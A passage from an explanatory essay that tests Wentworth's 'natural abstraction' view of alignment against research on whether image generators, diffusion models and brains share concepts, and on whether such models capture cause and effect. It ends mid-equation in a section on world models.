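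This question matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. If networks reliably form the same concepts as people, it should be easier to tell a machine what to aim for.

### From trees to human values

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) begins with a computer model that simulates every molecule of some people. The model contains all the information about their values, but anyone who wanted a machine to pursue those values would still have to specify which part of the model represents them. Wentworth makes the same point about trees. A molecular model of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but someone using it to protect them would still have to specify which molecules belong to a tree.

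A single neuron, channel or direction in a trained network sometimes corresponds to a concept such as trees, which can make the network much easier to use. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrated this with the tree units of a GAN. He argued that the correspondence can't depend on anything very special, because it happens with a fair variety of architectures and data sets.

His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is still relevant far away. The positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air in between erases that information. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help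 any observer, whether human, machine or alien, to predict what the gas will do.

Wentworth expects a network with limited capacity to use such summaries, because it can't keep track of every detail. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that human values are part of the information it summarises, just as branching patterns are part of what "tree" summarises. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple way.

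The next step is to train a second system on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for human values, but the system might score well by using the representation that the first system learned. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people collected them. Wentworth gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the first succeeded, so the chance of both was between 7 and 14 per cent. His overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that people would select systems that only appeared to work.

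The tree units are weaker evidence of a simple representation than the essay suggests, because they matched trees only loosely and switching off 20 of them left almost half of the tree area in place.

StyleGAN2 is a better example in some ways, because one channel is often enough to control an attribute. The separation between the styles and the noise, which mostly moves details such as individual hairs, also resembles the distinction between information that matters at a distance and information that doesn't. However, the designers built in much of this separation by making the noise independent from pixel to pixel. Each StyleGAN2 model also covers a narrow subject, such as aligned portraits, which can be divided up in far fewer ways than pictures in general.

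### Trees or green things?

One reader of *Alignment By Default* objected that the GAN's tree units might track green things, because the grass also looked rather brown when those units were turned down. A unit can match a concept on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. A neuron that seems to represent human values might instead track smiles, dopamine or presses of a reward button, if these usually accompany the things people value. A system that maximised such a neuron could produce many smiles without producing much of what people value.

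Wentworth replied that a discriminator should be able to exploit a generator that confused trees with green things. This is a good argument about the generator as a whole, but it doesn't show that a single unit represents trees, since the rest of what makes a tree could be spread over many other units. Wentworth accepted that this was plausible. The church model also had a separate unit for grass, which is slight evidence that the tree unit doesn't just represent green things. Churches with green roofs, or surrounded by autumn trees, would be a better test.

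Values also seem less like a single thing than trees do, because people have many values and they vary between cultures. Wentworth was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values are.

Another reader called the patterns that networks learn "a joint property of the world and an inductive bias". Brains and convolutional networks both seem to have a concept of a tree, and neither seems to have one that covers only heads and thumbs. They may share these concepts because both favour local patterns made of smaller patterns nearby. A learner without that bias might form different concepts. A critic of *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubts that love or humour would be natural concepts for a mind built differently from ours.

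Wentworth's own work with image generators has had mixed results. In a discussion of the 2022 update to *The Plan*, his research programme, he reported that calculating "local" natural abstractions in a small generator of handwritten digits "worked quite well", although a similar attempt in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, basically failed. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and a colleague spent three to four months trying to build an image editor from the theory, and it did not work very well. Their goal was more ambitious than before. They wanted edits such as moving one person's head, whereas any natural-looking movement had been enough for the digits.

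At the end of 2025, Wentworth still described the search for what trained networks have in common as "wide open". Most of the experimental evidence comes from other researchers.

### Two face models trained separately

The simplest comparison is between two StyleGAN2 models trained on the same portraits from different random starting weights. In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) made this comparison as a control for a retraining experiment. They used the region search from the original StyleSpace work with a stricter rule, counting a channel as local only if it acted most strongly on the same region in more than 75 per cent of pictures.

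They then counted how many of the first model's local channels had the same layer, number and region in another model:

| Region | Local channels in first model | Shared with separately trained model | Shared after retraining on painted portraits | Shared after retraining on dogs, then on faces again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 19 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Eyes | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Ears | 41 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
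| Nose | 21 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Mouth | 32 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Neck | 46 | 1 | 18 | 15 |
| Clothes | 34 | 1 | 13 | 19 |
| Hair | 62 | 2 | 10 | 33 |
| Total | 260 | 5 | 96 | 117 |

Only five channels affect the same region in both of the separately trained models, which is about what chance would produce. There were 22 channel positions that were local in both models, and pairing them at random would give about four matches.

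We should expect this even if the models had learned exactly the same controls. Someone could renumber the feature maps in a layer, adjust the weights to match, and get the same pictures, so nothing in training favours putting the smile at channel 501. The number of channels per region is more informative. The second model had 44 channels for ears, 43 for the neck and 5 for the eyes, close to the first model's 41, 46 and 5, though it had 85 for hair instead of 62. The two models seem to have similar proportions of channels for each region, but the counts don't show whether their ear channels do the same things.

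The retrained models started from the first model's weights. Channels for smiles, bangs and gaze still worked in painted portraits and cartoons. After retraining on dogs, 13 of the 62 hair channels controlled the dogs' ears, and the control for hair length changed ear length. Controls for glasses and lipstick seemed to do nothing in the dog model. Only 2 of the 41 ear channels still controlled ears there, but 20 did after the researchers retrained the dog model on human faces. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues conclude that these controls were still present in the dog model, but hidden.

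Channels might keep their roles only because eyes and mouths stay in the same places. To check this, the researchers retrained the face model on portraits shifted right, shifted down or turned upside down, and followed five channels. The channels kept their function in 11 of the 15 cases, but in only 2 of the 5 with upside-down faces.

All this is evidence that the retrained models inherited their channels, since they started with them. When the new subject was similar to the original, the layers that compute the styles hardly changed, and the convolutions adapted to the styles they received. To find out whether networks converge on the same units, researchers have to match units across networks by what the units respond to, regardless of their position.

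### Matching units by their responses

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared three GANs, including StyleGAN2, with five networks that analyse pictures. One of the five was trained with class labels, one with captions, and three on unlabelled pictures.

The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN and gave them to an analysing network. For each picture, every unit in either network had a map of where it was active. They measured how well unit j in the GAN matched unit k in the other network by the correlation between their maps over all pictures i and positions x:

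$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,x} \frac{F^{j}_{i,x}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{H^{k}_{i,x}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here F and H are the two units' activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and N is the number of values compared. The researchers kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They then looked for GAN units that had such a partner in every analysing network, and grouped those that behaved alike.

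The method typically found about 50 shared concepts for a given set of models and pictures. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, along with contours, shading and skin tone. Because the method uses no list of labels, it can find patterns that a segmentation network has no label for.

The researchers also tested whether the matched units affect the picture. Changing units directly left artefacts in large GANs, so they lowered one or two of a generated picture's activation maps and searched for an input code that produced the lowered maps. This emptied a glass of beer and removed food from a plate. Because the new code could change every other unit too, these edits are weaker evidence about single units than switching one off directly would be.

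One picture shows a dog whose tongue isn't visible, but the "tongue" units in both StyleGAN-XL and a network that analyses images were active where a tongue would normally be. The two networks had apparently learned the same shortcut. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't guarantee that their units match the concept a person has in mind.

The method can't match two GANs directly because it is hard to get them to generate the same image, so it doesn't settle whether two face models have equivalent smile channels. Fifty concepts is also a small number for networks with thousands of units.

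### Shared units in diffusion models

The method for matching units across networks failed on diffusion models in 2023. These models usually turn noise into a picture over many steps. The researchers suspected that each step depended more on the partly finished picture than on any particular unit.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, succeeded with diffusion models that need only one step. They generated 50,000 pictures and compared these models with three families of analysing networks, using models of about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. This time they kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons R followed a power law in x, the average number of neurons in the two models:

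$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so its shared fraction is about 40 per cent of the smaller model's. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

Dravid and colleagues account for the power law with a model of limited capacity. They rank the features a network could represent by usefulness, and assume that the usefulness of the feature with rank r falls off as r^−β, with β greater than 1. If s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron represents that feature, a network with N neurons solves

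$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that it helps a lot to make a blurred feature clearer, but not much to improve one that is already clear. In the best solution, the most useful features get clean neurons, and the number of these features grows as N^(1/β). With β = 5/3, the exponent is 0.6. The remaining features share neurons in mixtures that differ from network to network, so those neurons have no close match elsewhere.

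The model also predicts that shared neurons become cleaner as networks grow. In a rough test of this, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron had a single visual feature in common. In larger networks, it answered "yes" more often for the shared neurons and less often for the others.

These results partly support Wentworth's argument. Larger networks have more units in common, and those units are easier to interpret, but they are a minority, and their share shrinks as networks grow. A match doesn't show that turning up one neuron in a diffusion model would add glasses to an image, as turning up a style channel in StyleGAN2 can. The networks also learned from pictures that people took and collected, so some of the agreement may come from what people choose to photograph.

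### Comparing StyleGAN with a monkey's brain

An animal's brain is a more independent comparison, since it didn't learn from web photographs. In *Brain2GAN*, Dado, Papale and colleagues (2024) recorded from 960 electrodes in a macaque's visual cortex while it looked at faces generated by StyleGAN3. The electrodes covered V1, an early visual area; V4, an intermediate one; and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to more complex patterns. The researchers fitted regression models on 4,000 faces to predict each electrode's response from a picture's code, then tested the models on another 100.

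The w codes predicted the responses better than the z codes or CLIP's vectors. For faces, the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.53 in V1, 0.52 in V4 and 0.53 in IT. For more varied pictures from StyleGAN-XL, the correlation rose from 0.40 in V1 to 0.47 in V4 and 0.56 in IT. Dado and colleagues take these results as evidence that disentanglement matters for how the brain represents what an animal sees.

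However, the regression models could use any weighted combination of the numbers in w. Rotating w would mix all its coordinates but leave the predictions essentially unchanged, so the result can't show that single coordinates correspond to anything in the brain. Middle and deep layers of VGG16, a recognition network trained with labels, also predicted the responses better than w. w's advantage over z may only mean that z is a poor code. Dado and colleagues cite an earlier study that comes closer to a unit-by-unit comparison. It found that individual numbers in the code of a β-VAE, a VAE trained to keep those numbers independent, helped explain how single neurons in IT respond to faces.

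They also ran the process in reverse, predicting w from brain activity and using StyleGAN3 to draw the face. The results often matched the original's age, pose, hair and eyeglasses. The 2025 review *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* warns against confusing a realistic appearance with accurate content. Realism alone doesn't show that these reconstructions are accurate, because StyleGAN3 makes realistic faces even from random codes. Dado and colleagues also compared their reconstructions with randomly generated faces, and the reconstructions were always closer to the original. Most of the evidence comes from one monkey, though they repeated the face reconstructions with a second.

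### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also produce identical output with very different internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns that pixel's colour, so it draws only one picture.

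The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, until its skull looked identical.

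Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so its values can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could make the mouth taller or close one eye, while every such change in the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

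Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing the two halves of the skull, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that gradient descent towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large networks. They also looked at other combinations of neurons in the trained skull network and found no hidden order, and they found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

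It is unclear how far this applies to StyleGAN2. The skull network trained on only one skull, so its data couldn't show that mouths and eyes can vary separately, whereas StyleGAN2 learned from 70,000 portraits in which smiles and glasses vary. Kumar and colleagues reply that their picture represents everything a network does, with each pixel as one example. On that view, the data contained the symmetry, but gradient descent failed to use it. However, they acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a tidier network, and leave that experiment to future work.

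StyleGAN2's architecture makes one kind of fracture less likely. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the generator doesn't need separate weights for the left and right eyes. The skull network doesn't share weights this way. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of fracture, since earlier researchers found that networks evolved towards a fixed target picture were more bloated than the Picbreeder originals.

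Kumar and colleagues distinguish their weight changes from the usual edits to a GAN's latent code. The distinction is less clear for StyleGAN2, where a style multiplies all the weights applied to one feature map. In a layer with 512 output maps and 3-by-3 convolutions, one style scales 4,608 weights together. The clean edits therefore show that some coordinated changes to the weights are meaningful, but the individual weights could still be as disorderly as those in the skull network.

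Kumar and colleagues also give an example from a large image generator, the one in ChatGPT. In March 2025, it could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but failed to add one to an ape's, which suggests that it hadn't learned one general way of adding a thumb. The evidence is only a handful of pictures, and the ape pictures could have failed for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues expect later models to avoid such errors, perhaps without being any better organized internally, so correct pictures alone can't refute the hypothesis.

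StyleGAN2's four eyeglasses channels would make a good test for fracture, where a network splits one concept into pieces. If each channel works only on a different group of faces, such as children or older men, the generator has fractured the concept of glasses. If each adds a different kind of glasses to almost any face, having four channels is not evidence of fracture.

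## Does changing a channel show what causes what in the world?

Raising one of StyleGAN2's eyeglasses channels puts glasses on a face, so inside the generator, that channel causes glasses to appear. This doesn't show whether the generator has learned how glasses, age and grey hair affect one another in people. Ageing weakens eyesight, which leads people to wear glasses, but putting glasses on a young man doesn't make him older. A generator could have excellent controls for glasses and for age without representing which one affects the other.

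### Seeing, doing and imagining

Researchers often express cause and effect with a structural causal model, a framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, define it, such a model has four parts. It has variables of interest, background variables determined by factors outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each variable of interest. Each function computes its variable from its direct causes and some of the background variables. If age A affects glasses G, for example, the functions are

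$$A = f_A(U_A) \qquad\qquad G = f_G(A, U_G)$$

where U_A and U_G stand for everything else that matters. The equals signs work like assignments in a computer program. Changing A changes G, but changing G leaves A as it was.

An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and keeps the others. The notation do(G = 1) means that everyone gets glasses, whatever their age or eyesight. Causal questions then fall into three levels:

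| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How many of the people who wear glasses are old? |
| Intervention | Doing | If everyone had to wear glasses, how many people would be old? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | This young man has no grey hair. Would he have it if he were old? |

A collection of photographs is enough to answer questions at the first level. Questions at the other two levels require experiments or assumptions about how the photographed world works.

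### Three explanations for the same photographs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of people are old, and that 60 per cent of old people and 20 per cent of young people wear glasses. Out of 100 people:

| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Young | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

One model that produces this table determines age first, then gives glasses to 60 per cent of the old and 20 per cent of the young. Another determines glasses first, giving them to 32 per cent of people, then makes 56 per cent of those with glasses old (18 out of 32) and 18 per cent of the rest (12 out of 68). In a third model, neither affects the other, and a hidden factor influences both. For example, the photographs might come from two websites, one of which attracts people who are older and more likely to wear glasses.

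All three models produce the same photographs equally often, but they disagree about interventions:

| Model | Old people, if everyone gets glasses | People with glasses, if everyone becomes old |
|---|---|---|
| Age causes glasses | 30% | 60% |
| Glasses cause age | 56% | 32% |
| A hidden factor causes both | 30% | 32% |

We know that glasses don't cause ageing, but we can't learn this from the photographs alone. A discriminator that compares generated portraits with real ones would accept a generator built on any causal explanation that produces the same mix of portraits.

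StyleGAN2's structure is most like the third model, because it computes every style from w. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about fully connected generators, which correspond to a graph where one hidden variable causes all the others. If StyleGAN2 had perfectly clean controls for glasses and age, using them would give the answers in the last row. The 30 per cent would be right, but the 32 per cent would be wrong if age causes people to wear glasses.

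Controls that also change other attributes can suggest the wrong causal direction. When Shen and colleagues edited Progressive GAN's faces, adding glasses affected the age score much more than ageing affected the glasses score. If we interpreted this causally, we would conclude that glasses cause ageing, but a generator with the right causal model should show the opposite.

Kocaoglu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in CelebA's labels. They trained small generators to produce combinations of labels such as "male", "smiling" and "moustache". Each generator followed a different causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One graph had an arrow between every pair of labels, and another had the same arrows reversed. With both, the difference between the generated and real label frequencies fell towards zero. With a third graph, which had fewer arrows, the difference levelled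 off at a total variation distance of about 0.14, because the graph treated some related labels as independent. Comparing label frequencies could therefore reveal that arrows were missing, but not which way the arrows should point.

### Why a bigger network doesn't help

Xia and colleagues asked whether a sufficiently powerful neural network could avoid this problem. They defined a neural causal model, a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose background variables are uniform random numbers. They proved that for any structural causal model over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels. Neural networks can therefore represent the true causes.

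However, Xia and colleagues also proved that matching the data at one level almost never guarantees the right answers at a higher one. Here "almost never" means that the causal models for which the guarantee holds form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them. More photographs wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes a perfect match with the observed distribution.

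A trained generator could still have the right causal model under the theorem. Its architecture might favour that model, just as StyleGAN2's architecture seems to favour separate controls even though a rotation of them would fit the photographs equally well. But realistic pictures are not evidence that a generator has learned the right causal model.

The observed frequencies do determine the effect of every intervention if someone supplies the true causal graph and no hidden factor affects more than one variable. Kocaoglu and colleagues restate this known result. In the example, it is enough to know that the only arrow in the graph runs from age to glasses.

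### Would this man have grey hair?

Editing a photograph raises a third-level question because it starts with a particular person. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved that photographs and labels almost never determine how a picture should change under an edit, and that knowing the causal graph as well is not enough.

Their example, slightly simplified, is a young man without grey hair. In the data, 20 per cent of young men and 40 per cent of old men have grey hair, and ageing is a cause of it. How likely is it that this man would have grey hair if he were old?

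Imagine 100 young men, of whom 20 have grey hair and 80 don't. If they were all old, 40 would have it. If these 40 include all 20 who already had grey hair, then 20 of the other 80 turned grey, which is 25 per cent. If they include none of the original 20, then 40 of the 80 turned grey, which is 50 per cent. So the probability P satisfies

$$\frac{40-20}{80} = 0.25 \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{40}{80} = 0.5$$

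and no number of photographs can narrow it further, since nobody appears in them at both ages under otherwise equal conditions. Pan and Bareinboim's "true" model gives 0.4, and another model with the same graph and the same data gives 0.25. If the graph is unknown, the answer can even be 0, because a hidden factor might determine both age and hair colour.

The upper end of the range is biologically odd, since it requires ageing to restore some people's hair colour. If we assume this never happens, the answer is exactly 0.25. Research on continuous variables uses similar assumptions. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which counterfactuals become identifiable if each variable strictly rises or falls with its own background variable.

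Features without labels cause a further problem. Suppose half of all people are smiling at every age. In one model, ageing doesn't affect whether a person smiles. In another, it makes every smiling person stop and every unsmiling person start. Both models would produce the same photographs. The second is absurd, but again we know this from something other than the photographs.

Because a single answer can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim accept edits whose probabilities stay within the possible range. Editing methods that change only the apparent age and keep everything else as similar as possible fail even this test. They never add grey hair, so its probability is 0, below the range's minimum of 0.25.

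### Which changes should an edit bring with it?

Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, split the ideal edit into three requirements. If i is the original picture and i′ is the picture after feature X has been set to x′, then

$$P(i'_{x'} \mid i) = \mathbb{1}[X = x' \text{ in } i'] \cdot \mathbb{1}[nd' = nd] \cdot P(de'_{x'} \mid i)$$

The first factor requires the edit to work. The second requires every feature that X does not affect, directly or indirectly, to stay the same. The third requires the features that X does affect to change as often as they would in the world. In the paper's example, someone edits a picture of a woman in a garden to change the weather from sunny to rainy. She should keep her age and pose, but she should probably be holding an umbrella.

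StyleGAN2's grey-hair channel does well by this standard. Hair colour doesn't affect age, so dyeing hair grey should leave the rest of the face unchanged. But increasing a person's age should produce grey hair, at least in some people, along with wrinkles and perhaps glasses. Separate channels for hair, wrinkles and glasses don't contain information about how age affects these features.

A user can turn up all three together, as *StyleCLIP* users do when they lower its threshold to make someone look older. But then either the user supplies the knowledge of what ageing does, or CLIP supplies associations it learned from captions.

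Attribute Dependency, the measure Wu and colleagues used to compare editing methods, counts any change in a non-target attribute as a side effect. An age edit that left everyone's hair brown would score better than one that turned some hair grey, even though ageing does turn hair grey. This is reasonable for measuring how cleanly a control works, but a good score is not a sign of causal knowledge, because a set of perfectly separate controls behaves like a causal graph with no arrows between attributes.

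Entangled controls are not a better causal model either. In the CelebA-HQ photographs that Pan and Bareinboim used, 71 per cent of the young people are women and 66 per cent of the old people are men. An edit that follows these correlations to make a woman older will turn her hair grey but also make her look more masculine. Only the grey hair is an effect of ageing, and correlation alone is not enough to distinguish the two changes.

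### One changed style, and no code that produces it

As a rule, a single-channel edit also gives a combination of styles that no w would produce, and a short calculation shows why. Combining the affine maps of all the layers gives s = Aw + b, where the matrix A has 9,088 rows and 512 columns. To raise style k by 1 without changing any other style, a change δ in w would have to satisfy

$$A\delta = e_k$$

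where e_k is 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. This is 9,088 equations with 512 unknowns, and 9,087 of them require a style to stay exactly the same. If at least 512 of those 9,087 rows are linearly independent, as is almost certain in a trained network, the only solution that keeps these styles fixed is δ = 0. But then style k doesn't change either. In effect, the other styles already determine w, and w determines style k.

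Training only tests combinations of styles that the network produces. For example, three toy generators might each have two styles, s₁ and s₂, that are always equal during training. The first outputs s₁, the second outputs s₂, and the third outputs their average. Their pictures are then identical, so no discriminator could distinguish them. But raising s₁ alone by 1 changes the first output by 1, the second by 0 and the third by 0.5.

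The clean edits are a discovery about how the network works, because training it to match photographs didn't guarantee them. For the same reason, matching the photographs doesn't make the edits reliable evidence of cause and effect, since the discriminator never tested whether an edit shows what would happen to a person.

An intervention can legitimately produce a picture outside the usual range, such as a woman with a moustache, because interventions are supposed to break the usual links between variables. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call a change to a network's internal variables "faithful" if the original network could have generated the resulting picture. An unfaithful change may extrapolate sensibly to something new, or it may produce an artefact by pushing later units to their limits.

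Even if no w produces the edited style vector, some w might still produce the same picture, since different styles can give nearly the same face. Searching W for a code that reproduces the edited picture would test this. Karras and colleagues recovered StyleGAN2's own pictures almost perfectly from W, so a clear failure to find a code would suggest that no w produces the edited picture.

*FlexCausal* (2026) warns that setting a variable directly to a new value can move a picture into an invalid region, so it edits by moving through regions where the training data are dense. This should keep pictures realistic, but it can conflict with the purpose of an intervention, which is to change a variable without changing its causes. If hardly any women in the data have moustaches, an edit that adds a moustache to a woman while staying in dense regions may have to change her gender as well.

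### Parts that can be swapped

The best argument that an ordinary generator has some causal content relies on the principle of independent mechanisms. According to this principle, the mechanisms that produce the data do not influence one another, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For instance, a person's hair would grow the same way if they stood in front of a different wall. If a generator's parts can also be changed one at a time with sensible results, its structure matches the world's in at least this respect.

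Besserve and colleagues looked for such parts without labels. They generated two pictures from random codes z₁ and z₂, and copied a group of channels E from the second picture's computation into the first. The later layers then turned the mixture into a hybrid picture. Averaging the size of the change over many pairs gave an influence map for the group:

$$IM(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|\,Y^{E}_{z_2}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\,\big|$$

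Here Y(z₁) is the original picture and Yᴱ is the hybrid. They computed this map for every channel in a layer and grouped channels that affected similar parts of the picture.

In a β-VAE trained on CelebA faces, dividing the channels into three groups worked best, and the groups corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. When Besserve and colleagues repeated the grouping on overlapping parts of the data, more than 90 per cent of the channels stayed in the same group when there were three groups, but considerably fewer did when there were four. Swapping the face group put one person's features under another's hair, with no visible seam. The same method worked on DCGAN, which has no training term that encourages separation.

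Swapping channels also worked on BigGAN, which generates images of many kinds of object. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear sitting in a tree, and another had a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour. For both BigGAN and a face generator called BEGAN, the researchers had to swap channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect.

These results show that a generator trained only to match pictures can combine parts in ways that are rare or absent in its data, so it has learned more than which pixels occur together. But the groups are areas of the picture that the method finds by location, so it is unsurprising that they correspond to things like hair and background. The face photographs were also cropped to put these things in similar places.

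Besserve and colleagues define a group of channels as modular if each of its possible states can occur with every state of the other channels. A single style channel in StyleGAN2 can't strictly meet this definition, because the other styles determine its value. Besserve and colleagues suspect that single neurons are often the wrong level to look for meaning, and that groups are better. StyleGAN2's disentangled single channels work in practice, which is some evidence against this as a general rule, even though they aren't strictly modular.

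Even perfect modules would leave out how one thing affects another. In a causal model where age affects hair, the mechanism for hair takes age as an input. StyleGAN2's early layers can affect what later layers draw, but the layers are ordered by the scale of detail, not by cause and effect in the world. Channels on an 8 by 8 grid produce glasses, and a channel on a 64 by 64 grid produces grey hair. The glasses channels can therefore influence how the network draws hair, but the grey-hair channel can't influence the earlier layers that lay out the glasses.

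### Generators with a causal graph built in

Some researchers have instead given a generator its causal structure from the start. CausalGAN does this in two stages. First, a network called the Causal Controller produces labels in the order set by a given causal graph, such as "male" before "moustache". Then a GAN draws a face to fit the labels. One additional network checks that the labels match the picture, and another discourages the generator from drawing the same few typical faces for each label.

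Selecting faces that have a feature can give different results from setting that feature by intervention. When Kocaoglu and colleagues selected generated faces with moustaches, all the faces were male. When they set the moustache label to 1 by intervention, the proportion of men stayed at 42 per cent, as in the data, and the examples included women with moustaches. In the data, 76 per cent of people with slightly open mouths are smiling, compared with 48 per cent of people overall. Since smiling causes open mouths in the given causal graph, opening everyone's mouth leaves the proportion smiling at 48 per cent.

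The training photographs included no women with moustaches, so the generator extrapolates when it produces these faces. But Kocaoglu and colleagues note that it only produces them if it isn't trained for very long. Presumably the discriminator eventually learns that such faces are always fake. In this case, matching the photographs more closely makes the generator worse at showing the result of an intervention.

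The answers also depend entirely on the graph. If someone reversed the arrow, so that moustaches caused people to be male, giving every generated face a moustache would make every face male, and the labels would match the data equally well. CausalGAN shows that a generator can use causal knowledge that people give it.

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built separate mechanisms for an object's shape, its texture and its background. A fixed formula then combines them:

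$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

The mask m is close to 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, f is the texture, b is the background, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each mechanism receives its own class label, so the network can draw a mushroom-shaped object with the texture of a barrel in front of a grey whale.

Sauer and Geiger used these pictures to train classifiers on handwritten digits whose colours or textures matched the correct answer in training but were random in the test. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. These were the classifiers' test accuracies:

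| Training pictures | Coloured digits | Digits and backgrounds coloured | Digits and backgrounds textured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary GAN | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and separate mechanisms | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The ordinary GAN hardly helped, because it reproduced the link between colour and digit along with everything else.

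For photographs of a thousand kinds of object, Sauer and Geiger started from a trained BigGAN. Separating the mechanisms made the pictures less realistic, with an Inception score (higher is better) of 130.2, against 202.9 for BigGAN. When they removed the training term for either texture or background, the score rose above 195, but the mechanisms no longer separated. Realism alone evidently didn't favour this separation, at least for a network that started from BigGAN's weights.

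Pan and Bareinboim tested a version of this network on pictures in which one feature affects another. The pictures showed red or green digits, some with a blue bar at the top. Higher digits made the bar less likely. They were also more often red, though a digit's value and color didn't cause each other. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave the digit red, and the bar should disappear with a probability of at least 0.66.

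An ordinary conditional VAE often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar. The network with separate mechanisms kept the colour but also kept the bar. Only Pan and Bareinboim's model, which had the correct graph built in, stayed within the possible range. When the task was to remove the bar from a green 1, a change that shouldn't affect anything else, the network with separate mechanisms did as well as theirs. Independent controls therefore gave the right answer only when the edited feature had no effect on other features.

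*Causal-Adapter* (2025) tests how much the graph itself matters. The adapter is a small network that passes causal labels to a text-to-image diffusion model without changing that model's weights. One set of experiments used simulated pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. After moving the light, the researchers measured the error in each of the other properties:

| Graph supplied | Pendulum angle | Shadow length | Shadow position |
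|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
| Incorrect | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the light still moved the shadow, because the two were strongly correlated in the training pictures. But moving the light could also move the pendulum, which a real light can't do. Someone who looked only at the shadow could easily have concluded that the model had learned what the light does.

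The researchers then had the model learn the graph too, and it recovered more of the true arrows than competing methods. This result is consistent with the theorem of Xia and colleagues because the method makes extra assumptions. It assumes that each property is a function of its causes plus independent random noise, and that the graph has no loops. The method is also given measured values of the four properties in every picture, whereas StyleGAN2 received only pixels.

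## Does an image generator with such channels have a world model?

People use the term "world model" for many things, from the map a rat's brain holds of its surroundings to a simulator that a robot plans with. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria that researchers can test by experiment. The criteria concern what happens inside a network, because good output alone doesn't show that the network has a world model. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

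Suppose a network receives an observation of the world W, such as a camera image, and computes an internal state Z and then an output Y. A world model M is a simplified description of W, like the floor plan of a living room that a robot vacuum cleaner might use. The network contains M if two routes from the world to M give the same result:

$$\varphi(W) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(W))\big)$$

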